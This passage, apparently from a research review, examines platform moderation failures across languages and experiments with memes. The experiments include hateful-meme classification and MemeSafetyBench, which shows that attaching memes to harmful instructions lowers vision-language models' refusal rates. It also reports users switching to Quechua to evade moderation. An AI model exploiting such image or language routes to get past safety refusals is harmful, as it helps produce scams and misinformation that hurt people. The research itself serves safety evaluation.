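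BSR found no intentional bias but several instances of what it called unintentional bias, where a neutral-looking rule or system affected some people differently. It noted that it had no "ground truth" for how much content Meta should have removed, because nobody had data on how common violations were in each country. Its comparison of Arabic with Hebrew also could not account for any difference in how often people broke the rules. The inquiry can therefore support the claim that a missing classifier led to missed Hebrew posts, but not an estimate of how many.

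BSR made 21 recommendations, and Meta's replies over three years show how long the remedies took:

- **Hebrew classifier.** Meta (2023) marked this as complete, having launched one by September 2022. But after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the company admitted internally that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data, according to a Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpt from an article by the Middle East Institute, a think tank. In August 2024 the Guardian reported that Meta had a system for measuring the accuracy of its moderation in Arabic but not in Hebrew, as *Israel/OPT* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2024) relays.
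- **Dialects.** Meta reviewed two years of data and concluded that sending posts to reviewers by dialect would improve accuracy for the most serious content. Meta (2024) still listed the work as unfinished. The system launched in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis.
- **Blocked words.** Meta changed its process so that contractors could propose terms but internal experts had to approve them. In 2023 it said it knew of no comparable error since. This was the cheapest of the remedies and apparently among the quickest.

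In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, four of them by September 2022. One, on disclosing governments' requests to remove posts, was still in progress. The company had decided to take no further action on the other four, which included counting attacks separately for each targeted group and giving users more specific reasons for removals.

The count is generous because Meta's 2024 update had defined "complete" as full or partial implementation of what the company had promised, which was sometimes less than BSR had asked for. In the final update, Meta says it expects dialect routing to reduce errors but gives no error rate from before or after the change. Civil society groups had already complained in an open letter, published by ARTICLE 19 as *Israel and Palestine* (2024), that the company's action was insufficient. Without a measured result,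 dialect routing remains a promising but unproven idea for AI developers.

### The 77% figure

The most quoted figure on Arabic moderation is that Facebook wrongly flagged harmless posts as terrorism 77% of the time. It became public in October 2021 with Haugen's documents. No outlet clearly had it first, because Politico and 16 other American outlets had agreed to publish on the same date, as ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021) explains. The Associated Press story of 25 October, among the earliest, attributes the figure to "one report" inside the company and gives no denominator.

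Later accounts disagree about whether moderators or algorithms made the errors. The Associated Press blamed moderators, and so did Middle East Eye's *Facebook's Arabic language gaps leading to content suppression*, which adds that many Moroccan reviewers had falsely claimed to understand every Arabic dialect. Lien and Vishwanath attribute the same 77% to algorithms.

The more important problem is that the Associated Press sentence leaves unclear what the 77% is a percentage of. Read literally, it means that moderators would flag 770,000 out of a million harmless Arabic posts, which is hard to believe of a platform on which Arabic was the third most common language. More plausibly, 77% of the posts that Facebook flagged or removed as terrorist content were harmless. If Facebook had removed 10,000 posts on those grounds, 7,700 would have been mistakes, which is under 1% of a million harmless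 posts. Both readings describe a serious failure, but in this example a harmless post is about a hundred times more likely to be flagged under the first reading than under the second.

Other Arabic figures have clearer denominators, but they also cover only posts that the company had already acted on. According to the Associated Press, Facebook admitted internally that it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. People presumably appeal more often when they have a good case, so the error rate among all removals may have been lower. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study led by Walid Magdy of the University of Edinburgh, examined almost 450 deleted Arabic posts about the May 2021 conflict. More than half should have stayed up, according to the university's summary, *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025).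 None of these numbers is comparable with a model's over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, not the share of its refusals that are mistaken.

### Memes and one wrong entry in an image bank

Two Oversight Board decisions show how meme moderation goes wrong. The first, from 2021, concerned the "two buttons" meme, a cartoon of a sweating man choosing between two buttons. A user in the United States had covered the man's face with a Turkish flag. One button was labelled with a denial of the Armenian genocide and the other with a claim that the victims had deserved it. The joke is that a government that makes both claims contradicts itself.

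Facebook removed the meme as cruel and insensitive. On appeal it upheld the removal but changed the reason to hate speech, without telling the user. The Board overturned the decision. Most members read the meme as satire aimed at the Turkish government, though a minority thought the user's intention was not clear enough. Facebook had an exception for satire, but its public rules did not mention it. The Board asked the company to publish the exception, give reviewers time and local help to judge satire, and let users say in their appeals that a post falls under an exception. Facebook agreed to add satire to its public rules.

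Text-recognition software would have made this case harder, because the extracted captions are two hateful sentences, and the picture of the sweating man between them is what turns them into criticism. A system that handles captions and pictures separately can therefore remove harmless memes as well as miss harmful ones. The Board's members studied this one meme at length and still disagreed about what it means, so the "correct" labels in a large test set of memes deserve some suspicion.

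The second decision, from 2022, was about a cartoon of the Colombian national police crest, redrawn to show three officers beating a person on the ground. A user posted it in September 2020 during protests against police violence. Sixteen months later, Facebook's software removed it because it matched a copy that a reviewer had mistakenly added to one of the company's image banks.

Because the cartoon was in Meta's image bank, the software removed other people's copies too. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, so the software kept deleting copies. Meta corrected the entry and restored the other posts only after the Board took up the case. The Board recommended that Meta re-examine any banked image with a high rate of successful appeals and publish error rates for its banks.

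The feedback failed here more than the matching did. The company had about 210 human judgements that the image was harmless, but none of them reached the system that was making the mistake. Without appeals, an assistant's developer might not have even that much evidence of a mistaken refusal.

The 98% is the success rate among people who appealed over one cartoon, which the Board chose because its moderation had gone wrong. The Board takes very few of the cases submitted to it. Users submitted an estimated 339,317 cases in the third quarter of 2021, according to the Oversight Board's report for that quarter. Lien and Vishwanath note that in 2023 the Board received nearly 400,000 appeals and decided 53 cases, or about one in 7,500.

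## Field tests, surveys and interviews about platform moderation

Researchers outside the companies can't measure how often moderation fails from case reports. They need a set of posts and a record of what the platform did with each one. Surveys and interviews don't provide such a record, but they reach people who may know why the mistakes happen, including reviewers whose contracts forbid them to discuss their work.

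### What Facebook left up in Myanmar

The most recent count comes from Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). Between August 2025 and July 2026, the organisation looked for hate speech through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and tips from other groups. It kept a post only if its staff judged that international human rights law would allow or require restricting it. It kept 232 posts, and more than half attacked the Rohingya.

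Staff watched each post for a month, reported those still up, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report. They used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar that Facebook could not easily link to the organisation. The appeal counts below follow from the published percentages (15% accepted, 76% rejected and 9% unanswered).

| Stage | What happened | Posts still up |
|---|---|---|
| Staff found the posts | | 232 |
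| One month passed | 132 disappeared | 100 |
| Staff reported 100 posts | Facebook accepted 3 reports, rejected 89 and left 8 unanswered | 97 |
| Staff appealed 89 rejections | Facebook accepted 13 appeals, rejected 68 and left 8 unanswered | 84 |

More than a third of the posts therefore survived the whole process. Facebook shows the same notice whoever took a post down, so the 57% that disappeared in the first month is not a detection rate for its software. Other users may have reported some of the posts, and some authors may have deleted their own. Either would make the software look better than it is. But staff could only find posts that were still up, so the sample left out anything Facebook had blocked immediately, which makes the software look worse than it is.

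The sample also leaves out the most dangerous posts, all calls for imminent violence, because staff reported those at once. Three-quarters of the remaining posts contained slurs or mockery, and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or a security threat. Only about 1% incited violence, so software that looks mainly for explicit threats would miss most of these posts.

The audit measures how much hate speech stayed up, but it included no comparable English posts, so it cannot show that Burmese speakers were less protected than English speakers. In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal content and the most severe violations. Facebook's worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. An audit of English posts in the same year might also have found many still up.

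The timing of the rejections suggests another cause, largely unrelated to language. Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after staff submitted them, and most appeals after exactly 156 hours, while acceptances came at irregular times. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that a system may have closed reports automatically at a deadline, though batch processing could produce the same pattern. If reports did expire unread, this part of the failure has little relevance to AI assistants, which have no queue of complaints to clear before they answer.

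### The same advert in several languages

Testers who want to compare moderation across languages need the same content in each one. Global Witness, a nonprofit that investigates companies, ran such a test in South Africa in 2023 with the Legal Resources Centre, a public interest law centre. They submitted adverts instead of posts because an advertiser can schedule an advert, learn whether the platform has approved it, and withdraw it before anyone sees it.

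For Global Witness' *We need to kill them*, testers took ten real examples of hate speech against migrants and corrected the grammar. They submitted all ten as adverts to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube in English and Afrikaans, and nine of them also in Xhosa and Zulu. The platforms approved 112 of the 114 submissions. Facebook rejected one advert in English and Afrikaans but approved it in Xhosa and Zulu.

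A second test that year used ten examples of hate speech against women journalists, each in all four languages. Global Witness reports that Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved all 40 adverts, though YouTube limited the audience for 21. X, formerly Twitter, halted two, both in English.

The design is sound. Rejections were slightly more common in English and Afrikaans, but there were too few to establish a gap between languages. A platform that approves nearly everything in English can hardly do worse in Zulu. Results from other countries also suggest that language was not the main problem. In Norway, Facebook approved all 12 hateful or misleading adverts that Global Witness submitted, a quarter of them in English. In Kenya, Facebook approved the Swahili adverts but at first rejected some English ones, according to WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech*. Global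 Witness still counted the Kenyan test as a failure in English too. Tests of refusal have the same problem, since a model that already answers most harmful requests in English can't do much worse in other languages.

TikTok said that in the second South African test, its software had correctly flagged the adverts but a human reviewer had wrongly overruled it. Outsiders cannot check this account. If it is true, the classifier recognised the hate speech and human review caused the failure, which nobody could have learned from the approvals alone.

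Adverts are an imperfect substitute for posts. Meta replied that it may review an advert again after it goes live, so it could still catch a violation it had approved. The results may also be out of date. Fortune (2024) reported that when Global Witness tested election misinformation in the United States in October 2024, the companies, especially Facebook, did better than they had two years earlier. But those results are weak evidence that moderation has improved in Xhosa or Zulu.

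### What reviewers can judge from a translation

Lien and Vishwanath asked Taiwanese readers of four Mandarin posts and American readers of Facebook's machine translations of them whether each post broke rules against hate speech, graphic violence, nudity or sexual solicitation.

| Original | Facebook's translation | Meaning according to the researchers | Who objected more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 猴里屎也 | Monkey | You go die | Mandarin readers |
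| 賊婆 | Thief | Devious woman | Mandarin readers |
| 陣頭、衣服脫掉就是流氓! | When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug | Zhentou (temple procession troupes) are hooligans when they take their clothes off | Mandarin readers, but the difference was not statistically significant |
| 死忠粉絲阿 | Die loyal fans | Dead Chung's fans | English readers |

The survey also contained five harmless sentences, such as a birthday greeting. Lien and Vishwanath excluded anyone who flagged two or more of these, which left 175 of 274 English readers and 88 of 100 Mandarin readers. Across the four posts combined, Mandarin readers objected significantly more often than English readers (z = −4.42, p < 0.001), although English readers objected more often to one of them. The combined test counts each person's four answers as if they came from four people, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

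The exception shows that translation can also make a post look worse. In Taiwan, the phrase in the last row commonly means "die-hard fans", although Lien and Vishwanath read it as an insult to someone named Chung. On either reading, the English version contains the word "die" with no sign that it might be part of an idiom. Reviewers who rely on such translations could therefore remove harmless posts as well as miss threats.

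The difference in country matters too, because responses to the harmless sentences suggest that Americans and Taiwanese answered such questions differently. Before the exclusions, 36% of English readers flagged at least two of those sentences, compared with 12% of Mandarin readers. So a general reluctance to object probably doesn't explain why fewer English readers objected to "Monkey" and "Thief".

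Lien and Vishwanath had written accurate English translations but did not show them to respondents. It would have been a better comparison to show those to half of the Americans and Facebook's versions to the other half, because any difference would have come from the translation. The results would still describe ordinary users, who lack a professional reviewer's training and detailed rules.

### What users remember

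Many users have their own view of how platforms treat their languages. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. They asked, among other things, whether a platform had ever removed or restricted the person's content. Overall, 41% said yes, but the figure varied widely by language group:

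- Tamil: 57.8%
- Quechua: 42.2%
- Maghrebi Arabic, the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia: 41.4%
- Swahili: 22.4%

Nobody checked whether the posts broke the rules, so these figures are not error rates. People who post often or write about politics have more chances to lose a post, and the survey may have attracted people with complaints because local digital rights groups distributed it. Swahili speakers reported the fewest removals, yet about three-quarters were worried about hate speech, which might mean that platforms moderated Swahili too little.

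The Quechua figure is particularly easy to misread, because some people in that group post only in Spanish. Interviewees told Elswah and colleagues that platforms often left Quechua posts unmoderated, so some switched to Quechua to write things they expected a platform to remove in Spanish. Many had seen platforms remove posts about politics and indigenous rights, so what they wrote in Quechua was not necessarily harmful. But their experience supports the concern that people will look for the language in which a safeguard is weakest.

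Surveys and audits can also give very different pictures of the reporting system. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) found that 45.8% of the Kenyan and Tanzanian respondents who had reported content said the platform had acted. In the Myanmar audit, Facebook accepted only 3% of reports. The two figures are compatible because the survey respondents recalled reports about any kind of content on any platform, while staff in Myanmar reported only posts that had already stayed up for a month.

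One of Elswah's interviewees, a Tanzanian content creator, had repeatedly reported an account that impersonated a relative. After a month without result, she emailed someone who worked at Meta, and the account was gone within two hours. The company was evidently able to judge a Swahili account once an employee got involved.

### Dialects, mixed languages and long words

Interviews are better for finding causes than for counting errors. Elswah and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including reviewers, company staff and activists, and held discussions with 39 language technology specialists. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 specialists in the same four languages, some of whom had worked at Meta, TikTok or OpenAI. Elswah took part in both projects, so any findings they share are not fully independent. Many of the specialists stood to gain from more funding for their languages, but they gave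 concrete examples that others can check.

Some language changes faster than the training data. Sheng, which began among young people in Nairobi, combines Swahili grammar with words from English and other languages, and picks up new terms from songs, memes and politics. A researcher told Shahid and colleagues that people spreading hatred during Kenya's 2022 election had borrowed a phrase meaning "I am not told what to do" from a popular song. They had used a different code word in an earlier election. A classifier that had learned only the old word would probably have missed the new phrase, while one that blocked the phrase would also have removed posts quoting the song.

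Other words change meaning between countries. *Shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more often means "gay" in Kenya. Kenyan specialists complained that Google Translate handled outdated Sheng better than current forms, while Tanzanians complained that it favoured Kenyan Sheng over their standard Swahili. Both complaints suggest that a developer's single score for "Swahili" may hide large differences.

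Specialists said that models did worse on Maghrebi Arabic than on more widely represented Arabic dialects. The models had little training data for Arabic in Latin letters, often known as Arabizi, or for sentences that mix Arabic with another language. Tamil speakers also often use Latin letters online, and what they write is usually closer to spoken Tamil than to the formal written language. Much of the available training text, however, comes from government documents and classical literature, so even a large Tamil dataset can contain little of the Tamil that people type.

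Before any classifier judges a post, language detection software can also mistake romanised Tamil mixed with English for Kannada or Telugu mixed with English, because the three Indian languages share many word roots. Companies that rely on such software may send a post to a reviewer who can't read it. A multilingual assistant has no equivalent routing step unless its developer adds one, so it avoids this mistake but can still misunderstand the words.

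Tokenisers can also lose meaning by splitting words in the wrong places. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", combines *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A split anywhere except between these parts breaks up a unit of meaning. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that a tokeniser based on the language's grammar had significantly improved results, though the paper gives no figures.

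Some older moderation tools lose meaning by simplifying text before a classifier sees it:

- **Stemming** reduces related words to a common root, as when software turns "beautify" into "beauty". In Tamil, it can reduce a word for nipples, which is common in sexual harassment, to one meaning "sprout".
- **Normalisation** replaces unusual spellings with standard ones. Tamil speakers may stretch the word for "yes" to show enthusiasm, but the same stretched spelling can be a distortion of "mother" in a slur. The software has to guess which word the writer meant.

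These examples help explain errors by older classifiers, but they don't transfer directly to assistants. Language models normally process text without stemming it, and they receive the stretched spelling along with the rest of the sentence. Poor tokenisation is more relevant, since language models still depend on tokenisers.

Specialists could fix some of these problems if they had recent posts, but companies have made those harder to obtain. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts, and TikTok offered its research data service only in the United States and Europe. Some researchers resorted to copying posts by hand or asking people to donate WhatsApp messages. A TikTok employee told Shahid and colleagues that companies had become more protective of their data after ChatGPT appeared because they wanted to build their own language models. Competition to develop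 assistants may therefore be hindering outside research on the informal language those assistants need to understand.

### Local rules without local reviewers

Elswah and colleagues found that American platforms such as Facebook and YouTube mostly apply one set of rules worldwide. This makes the rules easier to learn and may help companies resist governments that want to silence critics, but it can also leave out local forms of abuse. Tamil users said platforms failed to act on caste-based harassment because the American-written rules did not list caste as a ground for protection. Former Quechua reviewers said harmful terms stayed up because they had no Spanish equivalent in the rules.

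TikTok adapted some rules to each country. Its reviewers allowed Kenyan videos of khat, a stimulant leaf, but removed Tanzanian ones. But local rules can suppress people who challenge local norms, and they don't guarantee that the reviewer understands the post. TikTok's contractor in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to judge Swahili posts from across East Africa. One former reviewer told Elswah that when a Tanzanian post was unclear, reviewers asked a quality checker, who was also Kenyan. The checker would tell them to decide, and they could lose marks if they got it wrong.

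Working conditions made careful judgement harder. Reviewers told Elswah and colleagues that they got about two weeks of training and then had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. Reviewing 1,000 items in an eight-hour day leaves less than 30 seconds for each. In the Tamil study, some reviewers received posts in machine-translated English without knowing the original language, so they couldn't ask someone who spoke it for help.

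JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion platform, uses little automation and assigns posts to reviewers from the country where they originated, so Rwandans judge posts from Rwanda. Digital rights activists praised the results, but Elswah reports no error rates. The platform has about three million users, and its method might be too expensive for one with billions. An AI developer could employ local people to write and check training examples rather than review every conversation, so the cost would not rise with each additional user.

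Local knowledge can help labellers recognise slurs, but it would not remove all disagreement. Shahid and colleagues describe a team of Indian activists and harassment survivors who recognised "shuttlecock" as a slur against Muslim women who wear the burqa, which other labellers could easily have missed. Another interviewee described a word that means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in another. Developers usually reduce such disagreements to a single label, so a model learns to apply one region's reading everywhere. Hiring more local labellers helps less if training discards the differences between them.

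### What the methods leave unmeasured

The methods differ most in whether they allow a comparison with English and whether they include content known to be harmless.

| Method | What it measures | Comparison with English | Known harmless content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit in Myanmar | Hate speech that stays up | None | None |
| Advert tests | Hate speech that platforms approve | The same adverts in English | None in the main comparison |
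| Mandarin survey | Readers' judgements of originals and translations | Yes, but with different readers | Five sentences, used to screen respondents |
| User survey | Removals that people remember | None | None |
| Interviews | Possible causes of errors | Participants' own impressions | None |

None of these studies submitted matched harmless posts in several languages to see which ones a platform removed. They therefore provide much better evidence of under-enforcement than of over-enforcement, even though many of the people interviewed complained about wrongful removals. They also can't test the prediction that harmless inputs are wrongly blocked more often in low-resource or mixed languages.

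Field tests are difficult partly because researchers can't responsibly publish hate speech to see whether a platform removes it. The Myanmar team had to wait for other people's posts, and Global Witness had to use adverts. But researchers testing a language model can send it the same harmful request in 20 languages, each paired with a harmless one, without exposing the public to any of them.

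## Experiments with memes: detecting hate and refusing harmful requests

In an experiment, unlike in a field test, researchers can learn which part of an input caused an error by changing a meme's picture while keeping its caption, or by removing the picture from a request. They have used memes to test two abilities. In some experiments, they ask a model whether a meme is hateful, which is what a platform's classifier has to decide. In others, they give a model a meme with an instruction and record whether it helps, which is closer to an assistant's job.

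### Memes that need both halves

In May 2020, Facebook opened a $100,000 competition for software that detects hateful memes. Simple models could often do well on earlier tests that combined pictures with text while largely ignoring the pictures. To prevent this, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues built the set of 10,000 memes described in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020).

The team started with more than a million images from public Facebook groups in the United States. Annotators removed memes that were not in English and any that contained a slur, since a slur is hateful whatever the picture shows. They rebuilt the rest on licensed stock photographs, and three people rated each new meme under a definition of hate speech that mirrored Facebook's rules. If experienced annotators disagreed about a meme, the team dropped it. The set therefore leaves out the most ambiguous memes, such as the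 one that divided the Oversight Board.

The team then tried to make "benign confounders" for each hateful meme. A benign confounder is a copy in which only the picture or only the caption has changed, just enough that the meme is no longer hateful. The paper illustrates the idea with a meme that is merely mean:

| Picture | Caption | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A skunk | "Love the way you smell today" | Mean |
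| Roses | "Love the way you smell today" | Harmless |
| A skunk | "Skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless |

A classifier that receives only captions has to give the first two memes the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that receives only pictures has the same problem with the first and third.

Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Trained people were right 84.7% of the time, and the best of Facebook's own baseline models 64.7%. The answer key was imperfect because it consisted of labels that one group of annotators had settled on, and the human score is how often a second group agreed with them.

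### How close the winners came

The competition ranked entries by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), not by accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful meme higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Accuracy also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Suppose a classifier gives two hateful memes scores of 0.4 and 0.3, and two harmless ones 0.2 and 0.1. Both hateful memes score higher than both harmless ones, so the classifier's AUROC is 1. But if it flags only memes that score above 0.5, it flags none of them, and its accuracy is 50%.

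The winning entry had an AUROC of 0.845, according to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020). *Hateful Memes*, a summary by the competition's host, DrivenData, reports AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 for the top five, corresponding to accuracies of 70% to 75%. The winners were therefore about ten percentage points less accurate than trained people.

VentureBeat's *AI still struggles to recognize hateful memes, but it's slowly improving* reported the leading scores shortly before the competition ended as "accuracies" of 83.4%, 85.6% and 85.8%, and concluded that the best systems were marginally better than people. The leaderboard ranked entries by AUROC, so these were almost certainly AUROC scores. VentureBeat calculated that the best system would misclassify 142,000 memes in a million. At 75% accuracy, it would misclassify 250,000.

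### How current models score

General-purpose models have improved greatly since 2020 but still do not reliably reproduce human labels on memes. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) gave four of the strongest models of spring 2026 a definition of harm and 354 memes about COVID-19 from the HarMeme dataset. They compared these models' results with those of models trained on other HarMeme memes, including MemePIVOT, a specialist classifier they built.

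| Model | Trained on HarMeme | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemePIVOT | Yes | Picture and caption | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | Picture and caption | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Picture and caption | 78.8% |
| BERT | Yes | Caption only | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | Picture and caption | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Picture and caption | 68.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | No | Picture and caption | 61.8% |

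BERT, a much older and smaller language model, beat three of the four general-purpose models even though it never received the pictures. It probably beat GPT-5.5 because it had learned from the training examples what HarMeme's annotators counted as harmful, while GPT-5.5 had only a one-sentence definition. BERT is unlikely to have understood the memes better. HarMeme also has no benign confounders, so a model can often infer the label from the caption alone.

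Specialist classifiers lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar memes. Sharma and Patil trained several classifiers on PrideMM, a set of memes about LGBTQ+ people, and tested them on the Hateful Memes set. MemePIVOT's accuracy fell from 76.9% on PrideMM to 61.1%, and the other classifiers did worse. Part of the fall must come from the confounders, which make the second set harder. But a classifier that has mainly learned how one group of annotators labels memes would also do badly on another group's labels. A platform may accept this weakness because it has one set of rules and a large stock of past decisions, but an assistant's users could bring it any kind of meme.

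Sharma and Patil also argue that general-purpose models cost too much to moderate memes across the internet. Claude processed about 96,000 tokens to label the 354 memes, and Gemini about 490,000. Cost does not rule out more selective use, such as the review work that Meta now gives to language models.

A model can also label a meme correctly for the wrong reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked four older, smaller models to label 500 memes from the Hateful Memes set and explain each answer. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme but gave a harmless phrase in it as the reason. LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but quoted words that weren't in it. All four models failed to flag a joke mocking a child with cancer. A model's stated reasons are only weak evidence of how it works, but a model that flags a meme because of a harmless phrase will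 probably also flag harmless memes that contain the phrase.

### Memes in other languages and cultures

The Hateful Memes set contains only English captions, and its labels follow one American company's rules. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, tested how well such labels apply in other countries. They machine-translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected the translations. At least five people in each of five countries (the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China) then labelled every meme in their own language.

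On average, the majority verdicts of two countries agreed on 74% of the memes. Agreement was lowest between the United States and India, at 67%, and all five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes. Some of the disagreement has nothing to do with nationality. When Bui and colleagues formed random groups of annotators from all five countries, pairs of groups agreed on an average of 79% of the memes. Culture therefore accounts for about five points of disagreement between the average pair of countries and about 12 between the United States and India.

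One meme's caption read "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the German annotators called the meme hate speech. Hundreds of people reported sexual offences in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, which set off a bitter argument over Germany's refugee policy. Someone who has never heard of these events has little reason to see the meme as an attack on anyone.

Bui and colleagues then compared the labels from five large vision-language models with those from each country's annotators. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input format, the model's labels matched the American ones best. On the English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of American labels and 63.1% of Indian ones. With the memes in Hindi, it still matched more of the American labels (about 70%, against 65% of the Indian ones). Writing the prompt in the annotators' language made no meaningful difference, and naming the country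 in the prompt generally made the match worse.

These results show whose standard the models follow rather than how well they understand memes. A model that copied the American verdicts perfectly would match only 67% of the Indian ones, so GPT-4o's 63.1% is close to the limit for a model with American standards. More Hindi text in training would not necessarily change this. Someone would have to decide whose verdict the model should follow when countries disagree, and a platform with one set of global rules faces the same choice.

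Bui and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to improve in every language except English when they supplied the caption as text alongside the image. For one open model, LLaVA OneVision, it rose from 58% to about 64% on the Hindi memes, measured against American labels. The models were apparently worse at reading Hindi lettering in a picture than English lettering, which is a failure of input encoding rather than cultural knowledge.

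Because all 300 memes began in English, *Multi3Hate* could not include jokes that only make sense in, say, Bengali. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used six existing datasets chosen to represent local memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. With English prompts and no examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.76 on the Arabic memes, 0.65 on the English ones and 0.61 on the Bengali ones.

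These scores do not show that the model understands Arabic memes best. The English memes come from the Hateful Memes set, which includes deliberately difficult confounders. Only 13% of the Arabic memes are hateful, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 87% accurate on them. The paper does not specify whether the scores are accuracies or F1 scores.

Comparisons within one language are more informative. Wang and colleagues translated the captions into English, as a platform might do before passing a meme to an English classifier, and every model did worse. In one Arabic meme, the joke is about a partner who complains during an argument, in words that Google Translate rendered as "You made me hate girls." The Arabic is a harmless exaggeration, something like "you've put me off dating", but the English resembles an attack on women, and the model flagged it. Translation also caused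 the opposite error by turning Bengali sarcasm into bland statements that the models let through.

However, the experiment may overstate the damage. Wang and colleagues translated the separate caption but left any text in the picture untranslated. The models therefore received the same words in two languages, and this mismatch may itself have caused errors.

Wang and colleagues recommend prompting models in the meme's own language, but their results only partly support this. Without examples, such prompts lowered the average score of four of the six models for which they report detailed results. GPT-4o mini fell from 0.62 to 0.55, partly because it overreacted to particular words. Giving a model one example of each label, chosen by native speakers, raised the weakest model's average from 0.31 to 0.58 with English prompts but made almost no difference to Gemini.

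### What happens to refusal when a meme is attached

In all of these experiments, the model only had to give a verdict. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether models would carry out harmful instructions. Its benchmark, MemeSafetyBench, has 50,430 pairs of a real meme and an instruction. The instruction is harmful in 46,599 pairs and harmless in 3,831.

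The memes came from public research datasets. GPT-4o mini sorted each meme into a category, such as false information or copyright violation, and listed keywords for it. GPT-4o then wrote instructions to fit each meme and its category, for tasks such as producing fake news or a scam email. A check removed instructions that did not match the intended task, and the researchers filtered out near-duplicates.

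Lee and colleagues tested 14 open models from three families, with between 1 billion and 38 billion parameters, or weights. They gave each model every instruction in three ways: alone, with the meme, and in a short conversation where the model first had to describe the meme. The table shows the harmful refusal rate for six of the models, and the last row shows the average of the published results for all 14.

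| Model | Parameters | Instruction alone | With the meme | After describing the meme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7 billion | 55.9% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 62.0% | 17.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 74.8% | 39.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 90.2% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 billion | 81.9% | 58.3% | 66.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | 38 billion | 82.5% | 68.4% | 75.7% |
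| All 14 models | | 64.7% | 39.6% | 47.8% |

All 14 models refused less often when the meme was attached, and the average share of harmful answers rose from 24% to 46%. Not all of these answers would have been useful to the person asking, as models completed the requested task in 31% of cases with the meme, up from 23% without it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 70% of the instructions but completed only 17% of the tasks.

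Larger models generally refused more, but adding a meme still lowered their refusal rates. The rate fell by 20 percentage points for InternVL's smallest model, 24 points for its 8-billion-parameter model, and 14 points for its largest. Refusal rates can also understate a safer model's weakness. The largest Qwen model still refused about 80% of instructions with a meme, but its share of harmful answers more than quadrupled, from 1.9% without a meme to 8.8% with one.

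When the meme was described first, 12 of the 14 models refused more often, though all of them still refused less than they did with no picture. Models complied most often with requests for false or misleading information and least often with requests involving copyright.

No model refused more than 3% of the harmless instructions when a meme was attached. This counts against the prediction that models wrongly refuse harmless inputs in unusual forms, but the test may have been too easy. The team wrote instructions to fit each meme's category, so the harmless instructions presumably came with harmless memes. A harder test would include harmless requests about hateful memes, such as a teacher asking why one is offensive.

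The rates are also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and Lee and colleagues tested no commercial assistant. WildGuard, the guard model that graded refusals and harm, judged the written answers without the memes, so it could miss an answer that is harmful only when read with its meme. Because the memes come mainly from English-speaking internet culture, the results cannot show whether a Bengali meme weakens refusal more than an English one does.

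### Is it the meme or any picture?

Lee and colleagues also compared memes with the artificial images that most safety tests use. They gave five of the models 514 harmful instructions with different kinds of image and averaged the refusal rates:

- No image: 54.6%
- Harmful words displayed as an image: 39.7%
- A picture made by an image generator: 33.2%
- A generated picture with words: 31.3%
- A meme: 26.3%

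Memes lowered refusal the most, and Lee and colleagues conclude that tests with artificial images underestimate the risk. But adding a generated picture with words already lowered refusal by 23 points, and using a meme instead lowered it by only another five.

Even those five points may not be due to the memes themselves. GPT-4o wrote each instruction to suit its meme, whereas the team drew the artificial images at random from another benchmark. A picture that fits the request might weaken refusal more than one that doesn't, whether or not it is a meme. In the conversations, where models described the image first, memes and generated pictures with words led to almost the same share of harmful answers (47.0% and 46.5%).

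### Two explanations for weaker refusal

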